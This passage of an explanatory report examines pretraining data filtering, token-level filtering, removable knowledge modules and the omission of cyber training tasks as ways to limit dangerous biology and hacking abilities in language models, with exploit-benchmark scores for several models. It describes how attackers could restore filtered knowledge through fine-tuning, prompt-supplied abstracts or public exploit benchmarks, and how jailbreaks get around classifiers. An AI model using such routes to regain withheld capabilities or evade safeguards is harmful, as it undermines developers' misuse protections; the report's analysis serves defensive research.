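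Running 10,000 steps costs very little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one full retraining run of this kind takes close to 10 hours on an H200, a high-end AI chip, and costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the number of steps is modest in absolute terms. Anyone with the code and expertise to run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand.

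They expect the training text to be the harder part to get. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, so they suggest a good collection might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. The $50 estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text. But nobody has measured how good the text has to be, and much of the WMDP money may have gone into writing and checking questions, which an attacker does not need. Suitable text is probably harder to get when the knowledge exists only in scattered or unpublished sources than when it appears in ordinary scientific papers.

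Filtering offers no protection when the prompt supplies the missing facts, as the test with biology abstracts showed. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model blocked this attack, and the combination also resisted example-filled prompts better than filtering alone. But when the researchers fine-tuned the model and then put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the combination failed, as did all their other defences.

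O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the filtered models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dual-use documents in two versions, one with subtle errors and one with glaring ones, and mixed the results into the final stage of pretraining. The false documents seemed to slow later relearning slightly, but they often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling real biology taught the models enough about the subject to guess better on the tests.

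### Filtering single tokens

When an otherwise harmless document contains a few unwanted sentences, a developer who filters whole documents must either keep those sentences or lose the rest of the document. Rathi and Radford avoid this choice by filtering individual tokens. They used medicine as the unwanted subject and tried to preserve biology, which is close enough to medicine to show whether filtering also removes knowledge that should be kept. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too small to show dangerous capabilities.

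Labelling medical tokens is difficult because a word like "virus" can refer to an infection in one sentence and a malicious program in another. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They selected 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then spread the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the 600, so that it would cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter". Running this tool over all the pretraining text would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a much smaller classifier, with 224 million parameters.

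They then filtered the medical tokens in two ways. With *loss masking*, the model still reads them as context but isn't trained to predict them. *Removal* also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Removal is more thorough but leaves gaps in sentences.

For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. When asked common health questions in conversation, the largest token-filtered models answered correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Some answers were fluent but false, including one that classified bone cysts as bacteria.

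Filtering can work without perfect labels, but when Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter noticeably less effective. A developer can compensate by setting the classifier to remove anything remotely suspicious. This also removes a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left. This approach suits a developer with plenty of text and computation to spare, though it lowered performance somewhat on every subject.

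### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as an *effective compute slowdown*. In medicine it was about 30-fold for document filtering and 7,000-fold for token removal, the inverse of the fractions given earlier. If $C_f$ is the computation that went into the filtered model and $C_u$ is the computation an unfiltered one needs to reach the same loss on medical text, then

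$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_u}$$

They plotted loss against computation for their unfiltered models, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and read $C_u$ off the resulting curve. This meant they did not have to train an unfiltered model to match each filtered one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that unfiltered runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation reach losses of 3.00, 2.70 and 2.43 on medical text. If a filtered run uses 100 units and reaches 2.70, the slowdown is tenfold, because an unfiltered run reaches the same loss with 10 units. Each tenfold increase in computation on this curve reduces the loss by just 10%, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a huge slowdown. A 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 17% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown a loss about 50% higher.

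The 7,000-fold figure describes how little the filtered model knows at release, not how much computation an attacker would need to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford tested that separately by fine-tuning the models on medical papers. For comparison, they also tested an unfiltered model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on unwanted text by pushing them towards a random direction. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the unlearned model to catch up with the unfiltered one. The model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many.

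So the claim that filtering is ten times as robust as unlearning applies to token removal. Document filtering had a small advantage in this experiment, but O'Brien and colleagues found that it outlasted post-training safeguards by more than a factor of ten. Shilov and colleagues' token counts for biology differed by a factor of six or seven, which is between these two results.

The studies measured different things, which could account for much of this spread. Rathi and Radford scored how well a model predicts medical prose, while O'Brien and colleagues tested specific facts. Medical phrases also appear in many kinds of documents, so a document filter probably misses many of them, and a model that has already learned some medicine has less to relearn. A keyword list that removes any document with two suspicious terms leaves much less of its target material behind. Document filtering therefore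 seems to resist retraining much better when it is thorough.

Rathi and Radford also checked whether lacking knowledge of a dangerous subject makes a model harder to control, since a model might need some understanding of a dangerous request to refuse it. After token removal, refusal training generalised better, and the models did not start refusing ordinary requests. But after document filtering, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so it had hardly learned to tell them apart.

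Models filtered by token removal could distinguish medicine from other subjects, but they were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all questions on a subject, but would struggle to train it to refuse only some of them.

### Larger models and removable modules

The models in these experiments are far smaller than frontier models, and Rathi and Radford warn that the effect of filtering might reverse at some size. A very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents the filter misses, or from a handful of examples in its prompt. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

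In the sizes tested so far, filtering has become more effective as models grow. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) compared filtered and unfiltered models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and found that the gap between them widened with size. Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend in protein models of up to 3 billion parameters. In that study, larger filtered models still improved on the excluded subject, but more slowly than unfiltered ones.

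The evidence on retraining is less consistent. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining relative to their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. The results may differ because Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same number of tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford used more tokens for larger models.

Each training run on filtered data produces a model with one fixed set of abilities, which is the main problem Roland and colleagues wanted to solve. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes their research, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason. A developer who wanted one version with advanced virology knowledge for vetted laboratories and a public version without it would have to train two models, which is prohibitively expensive at frontier scale.

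A method called GRAM adds a group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model for each dual-use subject. When the model trains on general text, it learns in the usual way. When it trains on virology text, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but the algorithm updates only the virology module. Virology knowledge therefore collects in that module, which the developer can delete before releasing the model to the public and keep in a copy for vetted users. With four subjects, a single training run yields 16 possible versions of the model, because each module can be kept or deleted.

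Deleting a module lowered performance on its subject about as much as filtering out the text would have, and retraining restored the ability about as slowly. A public copy without the virology module would lack the capability in much the same sense as a filtered model does, though the developer would still have the module.

GRAM is still at an early stage. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predict text, not how well they perform real tasks, and the largest model had 5 billion parameters. Anthropic has not applied the method to any production model and is not sure it will. Some dual-use abilities may also be so entangled with general knowledge that no method, including filtering, can separate them cleanly.

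### Anthropic's experiment with weapons data

Anthropic had tested filtering on CBRN text itself. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of recognising harmful documents, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge them. The researchers tested five of the six on documents that language models had written for the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, but running it on the whole pretraining set would have cost too much, so they chose a much smaller fine-tuned model that did almost as well.

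The ranking on artificial documents was a poor guide to performance on real ones. When Chen and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second stage after the small classifier, the filter did not reduce the model's knowledge of CBRN weapons, and the model's performance on the harmful questions rose slightly. The researchers think that real pretraining documents differ from the artificial ones, and that harmfulness may be too nuanced to define in a prompt.

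With the small classifier alone, they trained a medium-sized model on the filtered text and an otherwise similar one on unfiltered text, using the same number of examples for both. On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing scores 25%, so only the part above 25% can reflect knowledge:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 0.33$$

Filtering thus removed a third of the above-chance score. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points. If the two errors are independent, the share removed could be about five or six percentage points higher or lower. The models showed no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology.

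This is a much smaller effect than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two results are hard to compare. The unfiltered model in Anthropic's experiment scored only 8.7 points above chance, so the filter had little to remove. The questions were also multiple-choice, a format in which filtering had worked less well for O'Brien and colleagues too. Some of the remaining two thirds of that 8.7-point margin may come from tricks such as picking the longest answer, which no filter for CBRN text would remove. Anthropic also tried to remove only harmful documents, whereas O'Brien and colleagues discarded over 8% of all documents because of their vocabulary. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could bring the knowledge back.

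The post ended with suggestions for better classifiers and for extending the method to other risks, for example by removing papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers.

### The dispute over filtering at Anthropic

In early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against relying on filtering to prevent chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged its main advantage, which is that a model without knowledge of a dangerous subject gives an attacker little help with it, even if the attacker steals the weights or uses a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards).

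But Anthropic had found that removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively little effect on the model's abilities. Broader filtering had given mixed results. Wei thought more research could improve the results, but that success would probably require removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, which would make the model much less useful to scientists. Anthropic was not convinced that the reduction in risk would justify this loss. It preferred classifiers, which it can update whenever someone finds a new jailbreak. Wei did not rule out filtering for other purposes, such as removing subjects with few legitimate uses.

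Kyle O'Brien, speaking for himself, welcomed the account but thought people should not change their view of filtering much because of it. Wei had given no numbers. O'Brien asked how far dangerous knowledge had fallen compared with related harmless knowledge, whether Anthropic had filtered with a simple word list or in several stages, and whether it had tested textbook knowledge or long practical tasks. He also asked whether the company had run these experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

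His most specific point was that Anthropic may have overestimated how much filtering harms scientific knowledge if it removed dangerous documents without adding general biology text in their place. In his own project, adding such text had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. In the published experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the removed documents with the same number from a larger pool, but they do not report choosing them from nearby subjects.

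There is little published evidence on how filtering affects research-level biology in strong models. O'Brien shows that a filtered model keeps school and college biology, but a model of 6.9 billion parameters is too weak to show what happens to research-level biology, which Wei worries about losing. Wei's claim concerns much stronger models, but Anthropic has not published the experiments behind it. The one experiment it did publish supports the claim that narrow filtering has a limited effect. It provides little evidence on how much broad filtering would reduce harmless capabilities, since the chosen filter caused no significant loss on tests of those capabilities.

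Anthropic's concern about how broad the subject is seems to have been real, since a few months after the exchange it gave Fable 5 its broad block on biology and chemistry. The block made the model a good deal less useful to the public for science, much as a broad filter would have. But Anthropic can lift the block for verified biologists, while a filtered model would first need further training on the missing text. O'Brien suggested training a separate version on that text and restricting it to registered users.

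Finally, O'Brien argued that Wei could prefer classifiers because Anthropic runs its models itself, but that the developer of an open-weight model has few ways to limit misuse besides filtering. This seems right, so both could be correct about the models they work on. A filter that would add little to Anthropic's other safeguards might still be the best available protection for a model that anyone can download.

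### Search tools and reasoning

Wei also objected that models increasingly look up information and so depend less on what they learned in pretraining, a problem that even a perfect filter would not solve. Anthropic had tried to address this too, but the result did not give it enough assurance against misuse. Wei did not describe the attempt.

One can extend the objection into a dilemma. Suppose a filter has removed every trace of a dangerous subject from the training data, but the model can still find it on the web. The developer then needs a safeguard, such as a classifier or refusal training, to stop the model from searching for the subject or using what it finds. If the safeguard works, it would also have stopped a model that already knew the subject, so the filter seems unnecessary. If the safeguard fails, the model can get the information anyway, so the filter does not help.

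A filter can make an attack harder even when it can't prevent it, and a search tool may not fully replace the knowledge that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can connect a model to a search tool could also search directly, so having the model retrieve a published fact gives that person little additional help. A capable model might still help a lot by choosing what to look for, reading hundreds of papers, and combining them into a plan. How much a filter protects therefore depends on whether the hard part is finding the facts or understanding them.

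The experiments cover only the easiest form of retrieval, in which the prompt already contains the relevant abstract. On a real project, a filtered model would have to detect that it lacked information, search for it, and pick out the right source among many poor ones, with no background in the subject. It might do much worse at this than an unfiltered model with the same search tool.

A model might also recover the filtered knowledge by reasoning. People worked out today's dangerous technologies from more basic science, so a sufficiently intelligent model could in principle do the same. No filter could prevent this without also removing the basic science. In the discussion of Wei's post, one sceptic replied that nobody had offered evidence that this happens. The models in the filtering experiments were too weak to test it, so the results are little evidence about whether a frontier model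 could work out a missing subject.

Rathi and Radford see one advantage even then. A model that has to work out a subject step by step produces much more reasoning text than one that can recall the answer, which gives a classifier more text in which to detect a dangerous request. This helps a company that monitors its own model, but not when someone else runs the model on their own computer.

### What Anthropic filtered for Claude Opus 4

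Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is an obvious production model to check for weapons filtering because it was the first model Anthropic deployed under AI Safety Level 3. These protections are for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain CBRN weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could provide such help, but could no longer rule it out.

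In the system card, Anthropic writes that it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods" in training, "including deduplication and classification". Deduplication removes repeated documents. Classification could mean removing weapons-related text, but equally spam or poorly written pages. The description omits which subjects the classifiers detected and how much text they removed. O'Brien and colleagues cite this system card among several public mentions of filtering for harmful content, and complain that none of them gives these details.

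Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the measures that protect the model against misuse, including real-time classifiers, later monitoring of conversations, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and exemptions for vetted users. The list does not include pretraining filtering. All the measures restrict access to the model or help Anthropic detect misuse, and none changes what the weights contain.

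A commenter on Wei's post wrote that Anthropic had filtered some CBRN text for Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the threshold for these protections, but that the model was not clearly below it. This fits the general wording of the system card, but neither the card's account of the training data nor the list of protections mentions such an attempt. Chen and colleagues, writing three months after the release, do not link their experiment to any named Claude model.

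The test results can't settle whether Opus 4 is missing knowledge about biological weapons. It did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions on the subject, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 did better on 18. Anthropic considers this test unreliable because people graded the answers by hand, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence of missing knowledge. In another trial, participants had up to two days to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. They scored 63% on average with a version of Opus 4 without safeguards, and 25% with only basic internet resources. The model clearly helped, although every plan still contained critical failures.

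Even a large effect on planning would not rule out some filtering, because participants could use the model's research tools to look up missing information. Anthropic also gave the model search tools in its knowledge tests. Finding out what any filter had removed would require training an unfiltered version of Opus 4, at great expense, and comparing the two models without search tools.

Outsiders therefore have to rely on what companies disclose. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers said that the large companies could easily afford filtering, but "who knows if they do it". She attributed the secrecy to competition and fears about copyright claims. OpenAI has said slightly more than Anthropic, at least about its open-weight model.

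Anthropic's disclosures have not become more specific since then. For the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* again mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods". We know Anthropic restricted access to Opus 4's dangerous biological abilities, because it published the measures and tested a version of the model without them. It may also have removed some weapons-related text before training, but this has not been established, and nobody outside the company can say how much knowledge such a filter would have kept out of the weights.

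## Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 5: leaving cyber tasks out of training

A developer can also exclude material after pretraining, when it chooses the tasks a model practises in reinforcement learning. Anthropic has disclosed a little more about this than about how it filters documents. In 2026 it released several models in its Opus line, which is meant for everyday work and is cheaper than Fable, and announced that it had limited their cybersecurity training. The models still got better at attacking software as their general ability increased.

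Cyber exercises suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the result. For example, the model receives a program with a flaw and earns a reward if its attack reads a secret file. A model trained without these exercises doesn't get that practice, but it still has most of the knowledge and programming skill they draw on.

### What Anthropic said about each model

The first statement concerned Claude Opus 4.7, released in April. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that Anthropic experimented during training with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to reduce them more than its other abilities. We can't tell from this wording which method Anthropic used or whether it worked. Anthropic could have dropped cyber exercises, filtered documents about exploits, penalised successful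 attacks or tried unlearning, and each of these would leave something different in the weights.

In July, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* said that the company had intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. The announcement did not claim that the model's cyber ability fell. The cyber chapter of the Opus 4.8 system card, published in May, had not mentioned the omission.

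The Opus 5 system card, published on the same day as the launch post, uses the weaker wording quoted earlier, that Anthropic "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks. The difference could matter because a company that avoids cyber tasks presumably searches its training tasks for them and removes them. If it only refrains from training on them deliberately, it might keep the security problems that happen to be in a large collection of programming exercises.

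Neither the April statement nor the July one defines a cyber task. Fixing a memory error in a C program, for example, is ordinary software work but also good practice for understanding a vulnerability. Anthropic has also not disclosed how many tasks it left out, whether it kept documents about exploits in pretraining, or how the models compare with versions trained on those tasks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Opus 5's training data and methods among the things the company did not reveal, so outsiders have to rely on test scores.

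### Scores with the safeguards off

Anthropic tested all three models in the table below without their safeguards, so the scores reflect what the weights can do. ExploitBench is the test of V8 exploits described earlier.

The Firefox 147 test starts from 50 groups of crashes that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found in that version. The tested model must turn a crash into a program that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. It attacks the browser's JavaScript engine alone, without the sandbox that would help contain an attack in the real browser. It makes five attempts per group, or 250 in total, and earns partial credit for controlling a register, one of the processor's small storage slots.

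OSS-Fuzz is Anthropic's own test, named after a Google project that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs to make them crash. The model receives an entry point into a fully patched program, with no hint about the flaw, and has to find a vulnerability and exploit it as far as it can. The test has about 830 entry points in 228 projects. A crash earns the lowest score, and taking control of what the program does next earns the highest.

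| Test (safeguards off) | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: share of flags captured | 40% | 70% | 78% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox 147: runs with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Firefox 147: runs with at least partial credit | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any score | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |

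The most informative comparison is between the two Opus models. Anthropic says it avoided training either one on cyber tasks, yet the second, released eight weeks later, produced 99 full exploits on ExploitBench, up from 2. If Anthropic excluded those tasks equally thoroughly both times, something else must have caused the gain, and Anthropic credits general improvements in capability. This is good evidence that skill at attacking software can be a by-product of such improvements.

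Anthropic wrote that the cyber skill of Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model from June, also likely came from general capabilities and not from targeted training. The model wrote no full exploits in its 410 runs.

Two possible differences in training weaken the inference a little. Anthropic may have defined cyber tasks differently for each model, or added more programming tasks that closely resemble them. Opus 5's training data also runs to May 2026, so it may include more public analysis of the kinds of browser bugs used in these tests. Neither difference alone seems likely to explain a fiftyfold increase.

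Much less is known about Opus 4.7. In the May system card, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 wrote a full Firefox exploit in 1.2% of runs, compared with 70.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the company had not made publicly available. The attempt to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber ability might explain some of that gap, but Mythos Preview was also better at most other things. By the end of May, Opus 4.8 had overtaken Opus 4.7 on most of the cyber tests.

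### Finding flaws and building exploits

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but substantially worse at exploiting them. On OSS-Fuzz, the two models scored on almost the same share of targets, but Opus 5 completed 4 exploits and Mythos 5 completed 13. These counts are small enough that chance could account for much of the difference. The Firefox counts are much larger, with 131 full exploits for Opus 5 and 221 for Mythos 5.

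The Firefox results also show that Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 could all usually get started on an exploit but differed greatly in how often they finished it. Among runs that earned at least partial credit, Opus 4.8 finished the exploit in 22 of 172 (13%), Opus 5 in 131 of 218 (60%), and Mythos 5 in 221 of 225 (98%).

It makes sense that general skill would help more with finding flaws than with exploiting them. A programmer looking for an ordinary bug also reads unfamiliar code and works out how it handles unexpected input. Building an exploit requires knowing how a program arranges its memory, corrupting that memory in a controlled way and getting past the defences against this. Ordinary software work offers little practice at that, so a model trained without cyber exercises should fall behind on exploits first.

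The evidence that the two models are equally good at finding flaws is weaker than it looks. The Firefox test supplies the crashes, so partial credit mostly measures the first stage of exploitation. The other evidence comes from OSS-Fuzz, where scores may be near their ceiling. Mythos Preview scored on 76.7% of targets, Opus 5 on 79.4% and Mythos 5 on 80.0%. The later Mythos 5.1, which was better at building exploits than any of them, scored on 78.7%, according to Anthropic's system card for that model. If the remaining fifth of the targets are too hard for all current models, the test can't show which of the two is better at finding difficult flaws.

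The gap in exploits may also look larger than the difference in skill behind it. A full exploit needs many steps to succeed in a row, and small differences in reliability multiply. If each of $k$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole chain succeeds with probability

$$P = p^k$$

If an exploit takes ten steps, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time finishes 11% of its exploits. At 95% it finishes 60%, and at 99% it finishes 90%. These numbers are invented and real steps are not independent, but they show how a fairly steady improvement in per-step accuracy could take a model from finishing almost no exploits to finishing most of them.

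The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is smaller on ExploitBench, which gives credit for intermediate steps. In the mode with reminders to keep trying, Opus 5 averaged 10.14 flags and Mythos 5 averaged 10.80, a difference of about 7%. Across both modes, though, Mythos 5 wrote a third more full exploits. Opus 5 also came close to Mythos 5 on ExploitGym, a public collection of 869 known vulnerabilities, when each model had two hours per target. Opus 5 therefore lags at building exploits, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the test.

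### The UK institute's simulated networks

Outside testers found a much smaller difference. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested early checkpoints of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. The institute concluded that Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic reproduces these findings in the system card.

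Opus 5 completed the whole attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, in 8 of 10 attempts, comparable to the two Mythos models. No model has completed "Doing Life", a similar network with some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than either Mythos model, but completed fewer steps on average than they did. Only Mythos Preview has completed "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. Opus 5 completed fewer steps there on average than Mythos Preview, but more than Mythos 5.

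The institute judged that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it is inside them. This judgement does not extend to well-defended organisations. The simulated networks were small and had no defenders, and the software recorded signs of an attack without acting on them. The institute also gave the model a starting point and an objective. However, it expected a larger token budget to improve the results.

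A model that is worse than Mythos 5 at developing exploits could still match it here because the networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Getting through these networks probably depends more on noticing such weaknesses and combining them in the right order than on turning an obscure memory error into a working attack. Many real networks have the same weaknesses, so the model being worse at exploits may do little to protect them.

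Results from CyScenarioBench, a private test by the company Irregular, partly conflict with this. The test also simulates attacks with many dependent stages, but its networks include monitoring that responds to the attacker. Opus 5 solved 33.7% of the nine challenges Anthropic ran, compared with 24.4% for Opus 4.8 and 47.0% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 was also less consistent than the Mythos models in the later stages of the institute's defended network. Perhaps it falls behind mainly on defended networks, though nine challenges and three ranges are limited evidence.

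### How much did leaving the tasks out achieve?

The exploit gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 would measure the effect of leaving out cyber tasks only if Mythos 5 had been trained on those tasks and the two models were otherwise the same. The launch post does not describe Mythos 5's cyber training, and they are separate models that may differ in size, data and much else.

To see what this does to the comparison, let $S_r$ be Opus 5's score on some test and $S_M$ be Mythos 5's. Let $S_u$ be the score that Opus 5 would have reached if Anthropic had included the cyber tasks. Then

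$$S_M - S_r = (S_M - S_u) + (S_u - S_r)$$

The last bracket is the effect of leaving the tasks out, and the one before it covers every other difference between the models. On the Firefox test, the left side is 88.4 − 52.4 = 36 percentage points. Without $S_u$, nobody can divide these 36 points between the two brackets. If Opus 5 would have scored 52.4% even with cyber training, the omission had no effect on its score, but if it would have scored 95%, the omission lowered its score by more than 36 points.

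Some indirect evidence suggests that the omission had an effect. Anthropic combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index of general ability, on which Opus 5 scores 160.73 and Mythos 5 scores 159.46. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely, so the models look about equally capable overall. A large gap in one subject therefore needs an explanation specific to that subject, and lack of practice is an obvious candidate.

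Results in biology suggest that leaving cyber tasks out of training does not fully explain why Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 at cyber offence. Anthropic found that Opus 5 also trails Mythos 5 in biology research, and its launch post mentions no comparable omission of biology tasks. The two models did about equally well on automated biology tests, but Opus 5 had important limitations on long, independent research tasks. Mythos 5 may be better at long, difficult work of any kind, which would also help it finish exploits. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, likewise attributes only part of the model's weakness in cyber offence to Anthropic avoiding cyber training.

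Leaving out the tasks probably made Opus 5 somewhat worse at building exploits than it would otherwise have been, but the available scores aren't enough to estimate how much worse. Anthropic could estimate this by training a copy of Opus 5 on cyber exercises and measuring how much training it takes to restore the missing skill, but the card's cyber chapter doesn't include such a test.

Training the missing cyber skills back in could be fairly easy for someone who already had the weights. Public benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym contain hundreds of real vulnerabilities and software for checking whether an attack worked, which is most of what a set of practice tasks requires. To undo the filtering of biology data, an attacker has to find suitable text and teach the model a subject it has hardly seen. Opus 5, by contrast, can already write exploits about half the time on the Firefox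 test and would mainly need to become more reliable. Training a model of this size would still take a lot of computation and expertise.

### Classifiers around the remaining skill

Anthropic used cyber safeguards to make Opus 5 safe to release, rather than relying on having left cyber tasks out of its training. According to the system card, the default safeguards resemble those on Fable 5 because Opus 5 was stronger than Opus 4.8 and in some cases approached Mythos 5. They use the same sequence of a probe and then a classifier, and they block penetration testing (simulated attacks on a customer's own systems), exploit writing and the search for flaws in compiled programs.

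At that point, Opus 5 differed from Fable 5 mainly in letting every user search source code for vulnerabilities. Partly for this reason, Anthropic expected the classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than on Fable 5. The company's own applications send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, which is a sensible fallback because it could hardly build exploits even without safeguards, succeeding in only 2 of 410 runs. Security researchers and companies already in the Cyber Verification Program received a less restricted version of Opus 5 immediately.

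The effect of such safeguards is much easier to measure than the effect of leaving out tasks, because a developer can run the same weights with and without them. Anthropic did this for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities from a short description. With the safeguards on, the success rate fell from 73.1% to 7.1% for Opus 4.7 and from 78.8% to 1.0% for Opus 4.8. On the Firefox test, neither model scored any points with safeguards on. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked almost all of the ability that training had left in these models, but the tests did not involve disguised requests, so a skilled attacker might do better.

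Opus 5 has a substantial ability to build exploits, which Anthropic restricts. It may lack some further ability because it never practised cyber tasks in training, but how much is unknown.

### Opus 5.5 catches up

The gap between the Opus and Mythos lines lasted until Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the model at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. According to the system card, it matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation reported there. Three weeks earlier, Mythos 5.1 had produced full exploits in 245 of 250 Firefox runs and reached the top score on 17 OSS-Fuzz targets.

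It is unclear whether Anthropic also left cyber tasks out of training for Opus 5.5. The cybersecurity paragraph in the summary of the Opus 5 card began with a statement that the company had not specifically trained the model for cyber tasks. The corresponding paragraph for Opus 5.5 has no such statement. If Anthropic did leave the tasks out, general improvement closed the exploit gap in about two months, and the omission caused only a short delay. If it included them, the new training may have closed the gap, which would suggest that the earlier omission had mattered.

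Either way, the classifiers now have more to block. Opus 5.5 has the same rules on cyber use as Opus 5, but Anthropic has temporarily set its classifiers to block more borderline requests while it works to reduce false alarms. In tests of coding and computer use without the production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, and it helped with legitimate and dual-use security work more often.

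The safeguards have also spread to cheaper models. Sonnet 5 needed only protections like those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, because it was far less skilled at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. Its successor, Sonnet 5.5, was the first Sonnet with the stricter cyber safeguards of Anthropic's strongest models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5*.

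## gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro: filtering before the weights are published

Anthropic can respond to a more capable model by tightening the classifiers around it, as it did for Opus 5.5. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on this, so it has more reason to change what the weights contain. OpenAI filtered weapons-related text from the pretraining data of gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, removed cybersecurity data from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Both companies published measurements relevant to how well the filtering worked.

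### Why published weights are harder to restrict

A downloaded model comes without the classifiers and customer checks used with a hosted one. It keeps its refusal training, but anyone who has the weights can remove that with further training.

A company that offers an open-weight model to its customers can put a classifier in front of it. This restricts those customers, but an attacker with a private copy will run the model without the classifier.

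The developer of an open model also can't repair a safeguard that turns out to be weak. In June 2026, Anthropic needed less than three weeks to add a classifier against a newly reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. Moonshot could publish a corrected model, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. A restriction on such a model therefore has to withstand every technique that people invent while the model is still worth using.

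Hardware limits who can take advantage of this, though much less for small models than for large ones. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. For Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips. Few people own that many, but a well-funded group could rent them.

In practice, once a model's weights are published, a capability stays restricted only if the weights lack it, and only until somebody trains it back in. Filtering appeals to open-weight developers because research models trained on filtered data resisted such retraining for much longer than models with safeguards added later. But trusted users, such as a hospital's security team, lose the capability too.

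### What OpenAI filtered from gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and the company had postponed them in July over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. The numbers in the names are approximate parameter counts in billions.

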